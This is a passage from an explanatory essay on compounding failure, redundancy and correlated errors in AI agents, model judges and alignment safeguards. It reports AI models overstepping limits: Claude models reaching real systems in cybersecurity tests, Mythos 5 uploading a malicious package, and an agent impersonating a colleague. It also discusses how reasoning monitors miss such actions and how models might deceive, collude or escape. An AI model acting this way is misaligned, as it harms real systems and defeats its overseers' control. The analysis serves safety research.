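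For each test, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with each one separately, and with both. They kept only the cases in which the first three runs were safe and neither update alone had made the agent less useful. Nobody had designed the updates to cause harm.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
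| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

A triple counted only if each update and each pair within it was safe on its own, so checking all the pairs would have missed those 18 failures. Zhang and colleagues also required evidence from the run, such as the agent's tool calls, that the combination caused the violation, which makes it less likely that they counted random slips. The rates are a poor guide to other systems, because they differ by a factor of about ten between benchmarks and all the runs used one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B.

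Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten stored versions each of an agent's memories, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 possible pairs and triples across the three types, and one more version of any of them adds 120. Zhang and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks combinations only as they arise during a task. It cut the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each benchmark while checking between a fifth and a third of the agents' actions.

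### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4. These figures do not compare failure rates, so they are weaker evidence for compounding than they seem.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams used both a coordinator and debate. The third column below is calculated from the completion rates.

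| Structure | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the text that the agents produced. It could not be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks and a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a more general limit by adding up the agents' failure chances. If n equally reliable agents each handle one subtask, the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used at most four agents. They put the ratio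 of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their amplification figure did not significantly predict success after they accounted for other features of the teams.

The results also varied widely by task. Centralised teams completed 63% of financial analysis tasks, compared with 35% for single agents, because the work splits into parts that agents can research separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, independent teams completed 17% and single agents 57%. Each team was allowed the same total amount of reasoning as a single agent, so each member could do less of it. Some of the loss in performance may come from this limit rather than from errors spreading between agents.

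Kim and colleagues measured one type of error that arises only between agents, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Its rate was zero in independent teams, which exchange no messages, 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated communication rules. Hybrid teams still completed nearly as many tasks as single agents, so a sizeable rate of interaction failures need not reduce overall reliability by the same amount.

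## When does redundancy cancel the compounding?

Redundancy means having extra parts or checks that can do the job when another fails. It can reduce the chance of failure as fast as extra steps increase it. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, and catching a fault once is enough to stop it, only 0.1% (0.1³) of faults get past all three.

Sometimes the parts give conflicting answers and nobody knows which is right. The system can then follow the majority. If each part is wrong 10% of the time, a two-out-of-three majority fails when exactly two parts are wrong or all three are:

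3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

That is 28 times the failure rate of the three checks, but requiring a majority also protects against false alarms. Suppose each check raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. The system will stop needlessly in 27% of those cases if one alarm is enough to stop it, but in 2.8% if it takes two.

Copying individual parts improves reliability much more than copying a whole system. A system that needs all 100 of its parts, each of which fails 1% of the time, works 37% of the time. Three complete copies, any one of which is enough, raise that to 75%. Three copies of every part raise it to 99.99%, provided the system can switch to whichever copy works. Copying every part is more reliable because three faults disable the system only if they hit all three copies of the same part, whereas one fault anywhere in each complete copy disables all three.

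### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied redundancy to every step of a long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. By the product rule, a model that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing.

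MAKER used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model, for each move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had k more votes than any other.

To find the chance that the right answer wins, suppose that votes are independent and each is right with probability p. Suppose also that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k right ones. The probability of that exact sequence is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, and one side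 always gets k ahead eventually, so

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing s steps without an error is this number raised to the power s. For a million steps and a model that is right 99% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Required lead k | Chance that a wrong answer wins at one step | Chance of a million steps without error | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
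| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

The product rule still holds here. Voting works because it raises the reliability of each step faster than the extra steps lower the product. As long as the overall risk is small, it is about s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, so keeping it below a limit δ requires

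k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, raising the lead k by one divides the risk of error at each step by 99, so a task can have 99 times as many steps at about the same overall risk. A lead of 5 would give a 90% chance of completing a billion steps without error.

A task of s steps takes approximately s × k/(2p − 1) model calls, where k is the required lead in votes and p is the model's accuracy per step. The number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps because longer tasks need a larger lead. Going from a million steps with a lead of 4 to a billion with a lead of 5 takes 1,250 times as many calls. The model's accuracy matters more than the task's length. To have at least a 90% chance of completing a million steps, a model that is right 90% of the time needs a lead of 8 and about 10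 votes per step. One that is right 60% of the time needs a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step, and no lead is enough for one that is right only half the time.

The task must be split into small steps to keep the cost of voting down. At 99% accuracy per step, a block of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so two correct votes for the same block would be extremely rare. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that voting on such blocks would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single steps.

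In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one in a thousand normal-length answers wrong, but MAKER, using a lead of 3, completed every move correctly. Because every prompt included the strategy, the run shows that a system can reliably carry out a known plan, but not that it can find one. In a preliminary test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues also let agents vote on how to split the problem. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones.

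### When more votes make things worse

MAKER's errors were not fully independent. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong far more often when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. MAKER therefore discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, which made double errors rarer.

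Even so, one step took 18 votes to decide. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers for that step. In both, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The right answer won because it was still the most common.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They also supplied the strategy and had models produce one move at a time. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on a few "hard steps" the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes such steps worse. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of votes when the winner needs a lead of 3, but only 1.7% when it needs a lead of 10.

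A single hard step can therefore make a run fail, even if every other step is reliable. Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces in each block, but only from 0% to 16% with 12. Whether a puzzle contained a hard step mattered more than its length. GPT-5.2 with voting succeeded in 20% of runs with 13 pieces and 96% with 16, although the larger puzzle takes 288 moves instead of 195.

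Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagree, because a wrong move may lead to a contradiction later. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the 13-piece puzzles. But the method can't catch a mistake if all the initial votes agree on it. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so combining models might help.

### When gaps fill in and mistakes spread

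Agents can also help each other by sharing partial results. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse this with density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes that tracks how much remains unresolved after each round of messages. They divide a task into yes-or-no claims. An agent examines each claim and gives either the right answer or none. Other agents run checks that each cover several claims, so known answers can help settle missing ones.

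In one version, each claim belongs to three checks, and each check covers six claims and reports whether the number of true ones is odd or even. Five known answers then determine the sixth. Let e be the share of claims that the first agents leave unanswered, and xₜ the share of messages from claims to checks that are still blank after t rounds. A check cannot settle a claim if any of the other five messages is blank. A claim's message to one check stays blank if its own agent gave no answer and neither of the other two checks can settle it. Therefore

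xₜ₊₁ = e × [1 − (1 − xₜ)⁵]², starting from x₀ = e

In a very large network with perfect checks and few short loops, the blanks disappear if e is below about 43%. If e is 40%, the share of blank messages falls to 34% after one round and below 1% after fifteen. If e is 45%, the process stalls and about 32% of the claims never get an answer. A small difference in the agents' reliability can therefore determine whether the network recovers every answer or permanently lacks many of them.

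Imperfect checks leave gaps even below that threshold. With 40% of claims unanswered at first, 14.6% remain unresolved if a tenth of the checks give no result, and 33.2% remain if a tenth of the messages are lost instead. Recovery can also stall in one part of a network if every check that could help is missing at least two answers. In simulations, short loops raised the unresolved share to as much as 4.7 times the predicted level.

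Real checks, such as software tests, often pass only if every claim they cover is true. A pass then confirms all the claims, but a failure identifies the false one only if the others are already known to be true. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik give the example of a four-step proof with a mistake in step 3. The agent examining that step gives no verdict, but a check on steps 1 to 3 fails. Since other agents have confirmed steps 1 and 2, the mistake must be in step 3. If the agent examining step 2 had also given no verdict, the check could not have located the mistake.

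The model covers timeouts, lost messages and agents that don't answer. It excludes confident wrong answers and failures with a common cause, so the 43% threshold is not an estimate of how many misaligned agents a network could tolerate.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, studied confident wrong answers by treating a false claim like an infection. If every agent has d neighbours, the claim's reproduction factor is

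R = q × τ × d

where τ measures how much each link exposes a neighbour to the claim before the sender corrects it, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. In this model, a newly introduced claim dies out if R is below 1 and can spread widely if R is above 1.

More neighbours give an agent more opinions to compare, but also more sources of error. In one example, each agent is right 65% of the time and needs independent opinions from 16 neighbours for its majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, R is 0.64 for 16 neighbours and reaches 1 at 25, so each agent needs at least 16 neighbours but fewer than 25. With q at two thirds, R is already 1.28 at 16, so no network can be accurate enough and also keep errors from spreading. This assumes that every new link adds communication. If agents divide a fixed amount of communication among their neighbours,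 R stays the same.

Niu and colleagues also planted false claims in networks of six copies of Grok 4.3. Agents with two neighbours passed the claim to an average of 0.67 neighbours, and agents with five passed it to an average of 1.67. In the runs that continued until the spreading stopped, 20% of the other agents adopted the claim when agents had two neighbours, and 33% did when they had five. Six agents are too few to show whether a claim would take over a large network. MAKER avoids this kind of spread because its voters never see each other's answers.

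### Can alignment failures be outvoted?

These results all concern ordinary errors. Alignment only partly meets the conditions under which voting can cancel the compounding: the task splits into separate steps, the answers can be compared, errors differ between samples, and faults can still be stopped or undone.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting tasks finely would make AI safer, because an agent with a narrow job and little information would be easier to control and less able to join others in causing harm. That is plausible for an agent that would otherwise misuse broad access. But separate steps can look harmless while serving a harmful aim, as with the two agents that could leak customer records only by working together. Every call in MAKER also received the same strategy. If that strategy had been harmful, a million correct votes would have carried it out without error, because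 voting on single moves makes a system follow its plan more reliably but doesn't test whether the plan is good.

Answers are easy to compare in the Towers of Hanoi because each position in the solution has one correct next move, so votes can be checked for an exact match. Two agents asked whether a business plan is honest will give different reasons in different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judge would be another component that has to work. The researchers could also measure p in advance because they knew the correct moves. If people can't tell whether an action is acceptable, they can't establish that the agents are right more than half the time, and a vote identifies only the most common answer.

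Errors also have to differ between samples. If each vote has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, requiring a lead of 3 votes reduces the chance of a harmful decision to one in 730, but no lead helps against a harmful disposition that all the copies share. Redundancy is more promising when an agent overlooks a rule during a long run, because a fresh copy that sees only the rule and the proposed action doesn't have the long history that made the first agent overlook it.

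Finally, MAKER votes before a move takes effect, so it has nothing to undo, whereas agents with access to outside systems can make changes that remain after a correction. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for the remaining 81 turns. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name. Trying again can add to the damage, since an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat a payment. Ordinary software recognises duplicate requests by their content, but a model writes each request afresh, so the second may not match the first.

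Developers can correct some alignment failures, for example by retraining a model that behaves badly in testing. They might not be able to correct a failure in which a model disabled its monitors or copied itself beyond their control. Only a check that prevented such a failure would help. Even a small share of irreversible failures limits how much repair can reduce the overall risk. Suppose an agent commits a fault at 1% of steps, independently, and repairs 99% of these faults before they do lasting harm. It has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without lasting harm. If 5% of the faults are irreversible and the agent still repairs 99% of the rest, that chance falls to 55%. Repairing all the reversible faults would raise it only to 61%.

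## What happens when safeguards fail together?

Three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults let only 0.1% through, but many more get through if the checks share a weakness. In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together for one reason, such as a flood that reaches every pump or a design fault present in every copy. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit was useless because it ran the same software as the main unit.

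The simplest way to add shared causes to the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the chance that one safeguard fails, and β the share of those failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that the common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains. For n safeguards,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

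The first term is the probability of the shared cause, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause occurs 1% of the time. Each safeguard also fails separately 9% of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.07% of the time. All three safeguards therefore fail together about 1.1% of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.1% expected if all their failures were independent.

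| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | All fail if independent | All fail if β = 1% | All fail if β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

Extra copies shrink only the second term, so the risk cannot fall below βQ. With β at 10%, adding a fourth safeguard lowers the risk from 1.07% to 1.01%. Halving β instead would lower it to 0.6%.

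Nuclear engineers estimate shared failures from operating records. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of these failures at American nuclear plants, sorted by cause into component, design, environment, human and other. Its users mostly work with alpha factors, which refine β by giving separate shares for failures of exactly one part, two parts, three parts and so on. Two analysts classify each event and others review the results, but the classification still depends on engineering judgement. Shared failures became so much rarer after 1980 that estimates since the 2009 update have used only data from 1997 onwards. AI safeguards have no record of this kind, so any β for them is a guess.

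### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Copies of a program share all its faults. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having several teams each write a program from the same specification, then having the programs vote on the output. Calculations of how much voting improves reliability assume that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

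Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

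The shared faults were subtle. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero. They forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight tests.

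A model published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 explains how programmers who never communicate can still produce failures that coincide. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. For any given input, the programs fail independently, but some inputs are harder than others. Averaging over inputs gives

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(two programs both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

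where E is the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. Two programs fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard. Suppose that 99% of inputs trouble nobody and the other 1% defeat one programmer in ten. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Independence would predict that two programs fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000. The hard inputs play the same role as the bad world in the example of the 24 requirements.

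If two teams use different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance between how difficult the same cases are under each method. That covariance can be zero or negative, and if it is negative, two truly different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Separating the people is not enough to achieve this. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities.

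They suggested that the pattern might also arise because compilers and tests catch faults peculiar to one program more easily than faults caused by common misconceptions. If so, better testing would make each program more reliable but raise the proportion of its remaining failures that other programs share.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had anticipated several objections. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, so the results provide little evidence about faults in the connections between the parts of a large system.

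Knight and Leveson's data suggest that the technique can still be worth using. The average program failed 702 times in a million tests. Across all possible sets of three programs, two or more failed together an average of about 37 times in a million. Majority voting would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting might be much less reliable than the independent calculation implies.

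In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence implies that they fail together once in 100 million. Confirming this takes hundreds of millions of runs, about as many as measuring the pair's reliability directly, so the assumption does not save developers any testing.

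### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

N-version programming remained mostly a tool for safety-critical systems because writing N programs cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. Developers also use models to grade and monitor other models. A monitor that overlooks a harmful action has made an ordinary error, even if the action was an alignment failure. Evidence about such errors is therefore relevant to the reliability of safeguards, although it doesn't show whether different models share bad goals.

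*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. Among 349 models, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture.

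Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since a tempting wrong answer could attract any test-taker. These percentages also cover only cases in which both models are wrong, so they don't show how often both fail. The practical effect of shared errors is clearer when one model marks another's work. In the same study, models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

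Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this bias with nine judges and a similarity score that adjusts for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, including models from other developers. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model's answers 71% correct and a large Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

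Across 130 models, more capable models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues point out that these are correlations. To prove that similarity causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

How much protection does a second model add? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

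P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the product rule, and the second corrects for shared mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. According to the formula, two such judges would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. A second judge would therefore catch fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

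Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.56 give as much information about the average error rate as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. This limit applies to the statistical information in their votes and doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

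Adding weaker judges of a different kind helps only if their new information outweighs their extra mistakes. The errors of leading models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On a second set of 300 comparisons, which concerned the safety of responses, the mixed group was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

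Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing a checker from another model family. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Both checkers still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

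Under the formula, if two checkers each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if getting that lower correlation means using a second checker with a 25% error rate, joint errors are 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

Researchers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, each must be wrong about one of those claims. Counting such contradictions gives a minimum rate of shared error. The count misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues found that training a classifier on both claims tends to produce errors of this second type.

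Other studies found the same overlap in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote, rather than shared errors, may explain part of that gap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

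Errors overlap much less in some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had a major error in only one translation, and none had one in all four. But the study checked each translation for errors only if that translation differed strongly from reference versions, so it may have missed errors that models shared.

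### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Developers often describe their plans as defence in depth, meaning redundant layers of protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked which conditions would cause several layers to fail at once.

They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
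- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- Debate has two models argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.
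- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

Dung and Mai judged each technique against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Their table gives these results:

| Failure mode | Techniques rated vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
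| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Evaluating work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
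| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether each of seven alignment techniques is vulnerable to each of seven failure modes. They rated 27 of the 49 combinations vulnerable, 19 not vulnerable and three unclear. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the techniques that fit most easily into current training, are vulnerable to almost the same failure modes. Combining them may therefore give much less protection than their separate success rates suggest.

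Dung and Mai based their ratings on earlier research and on reasoning about how each technique works, not on new experiments. For instance, they rated RLHF vulnerable to extreme capabilities because people can't judge work far beyond their own ability, and safe from collusion between AIs because its feedback comes directly from people. Their text and table are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and expect new evidence to change it.

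Even a correct table of this kind could not provide a β. Suppose that three techniques are all vulnerable to a condition that has a 10% chance of arising. If the condition always defeats every technique, all three fail together 10% of the time. If it gives each an independent 50% chance of failing, all three fail together 1.25% of the time. The table would look the same in both cases. Like the programs that compared cosines, techniques that share a weakness don't have to fail on the same occasions.

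Reading the table one row at a time can also make a combination of techniques look safer than it is. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only failure mode that clearly affects both is dangerous generalisation. Of the two, collusion defeats only debate and early deception defeats only representation engineering, so both can fail if models deceive and collude. This may well happen, since a model that hides its aims from its developers could have a reason to cooperate with another model that does the same.

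The table is most useful for deciding what to test. It identifies pairs of techniques whose failures ought to overlap, and experiments could measure how often they do. It leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which Dung and Mai set aside but consider promising additional layers.

### One misconfiguration, several broken assumptions

In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test gave a model a fictional target and hidden information to retrieve (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet.

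That one error undermined several protections. It removed the barrier between the models and real systems. It also made the instructions false, because they told the models that they had no internet access, and this gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without the cybersecurity safeguards that it adds to released models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The barrier, the accuracy of the instructions and the safety of omitting safeguards all depended on the same network settings, so multiplying separate failure chances for each would have greatly underestimated the risk.

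The misconfiguration was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of this incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

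The model's own restraint was therefore a weak second layer. In a later simulation of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If those results hold outside the simulation, which is uncertain, containment failures would lead to serious harm at about the same rates.

Anthropic also found a shared cause of failure unrelated to the network. It tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The faulty reasoning that accompanied the harmful actions would thus also have made a check on them fail. Other safeguards did not have this weakness. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, and the cybersecurity classifiers that it ships with Claude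 Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

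## Can one success meet many alignment requirements at once?

A shared cause can make many requirements hold together, just as it can make several safeguards fail together. This helps in a series system, which works only if every requirement is met. How much it helps with alignment depends on how AI models generalise, meaning how training in some situations affects their behaviour in others.

### Hands, birds and composition

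Pessimists about alignment often focus on the point at which an AI system becomes too powerful for people to correct. Suppose two dozen things change at that point. Developers might anticipate 18 of them and prepare a solution for each. Some of those solutions will not work on the first attempt, and nobody will have prepared for the other six. One failure that nobody can correct may be fatal, so on this view it makes no difference whether the transition takes a day or a decade.

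Critics reply that the same reasoning would have made good AI image generators seem unlikely. An image generator has to draw hands and birds correctly and produce compositions and colours that people find pleasing. Someone could have listed two dozen such requirements, given each a 95% chance of being met, and multiplied these to get a 29% chance of success. But developers did not have to meet each requirement separately, because one learning process handled them all. Countless functions fit any set of training examples but produce nonsense on new inputs. Deep learning works because training favours simple functions, which tend to give sensible results on new inputs.

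The analogy is weak in one way, because developers improved image generators over many harmless failures. Early generators often drew hands with too many fingers in otherwise convincing pictures, so they did not meet every requirement at first. Developers could see these mistakes and train a better version. Image generators therefore show that one learning process can eventually meet many requirements, but not that it will do so on the first attempt, which is what the pessimists doubt.

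A developer that regularly prevented less dangerous problems would give more reason for hope than one that always fixed them after they appeared, because the second has shown only that it can make repairs. Developers might also strengthen their controls as fast as AI systems improve, which would keep delaying the point of no return and stop the two dozen changes from arriving together. But whether controls can keep up is as uncertain as whether alignment will work.

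### The effective number of requirements

One way to measure how much a shared success helps is to ask how many independent requirements, of the same typical reliability, would give the same chance of meeting them all. For n requirements with separate chances p₁ to pₙ, this effective number is

m = n × ln P(all hold) / ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

It equals n if the requirements are independent. If they all have the same chance and always hold or fail together, it equals 1. For 24 requirements at 95% each, it takes these values:

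| Dependence | Chance that all 24 hold | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 29% | 24 |
| Even chance of a good world (99% each) or a bad one (91% each) | 44% | about 16 |
| Four independent groups of six, each holding or failing as a whole | 81% | 4 |
| Perfect dependence | 95% | 1 |

The effective number can also exceed 24 if meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. Nobody has measured this number for a realistic list of alignment requirements, but experiments give some idea of which traits change together when developers train a model.

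### Advice that changed a model's own behaviour

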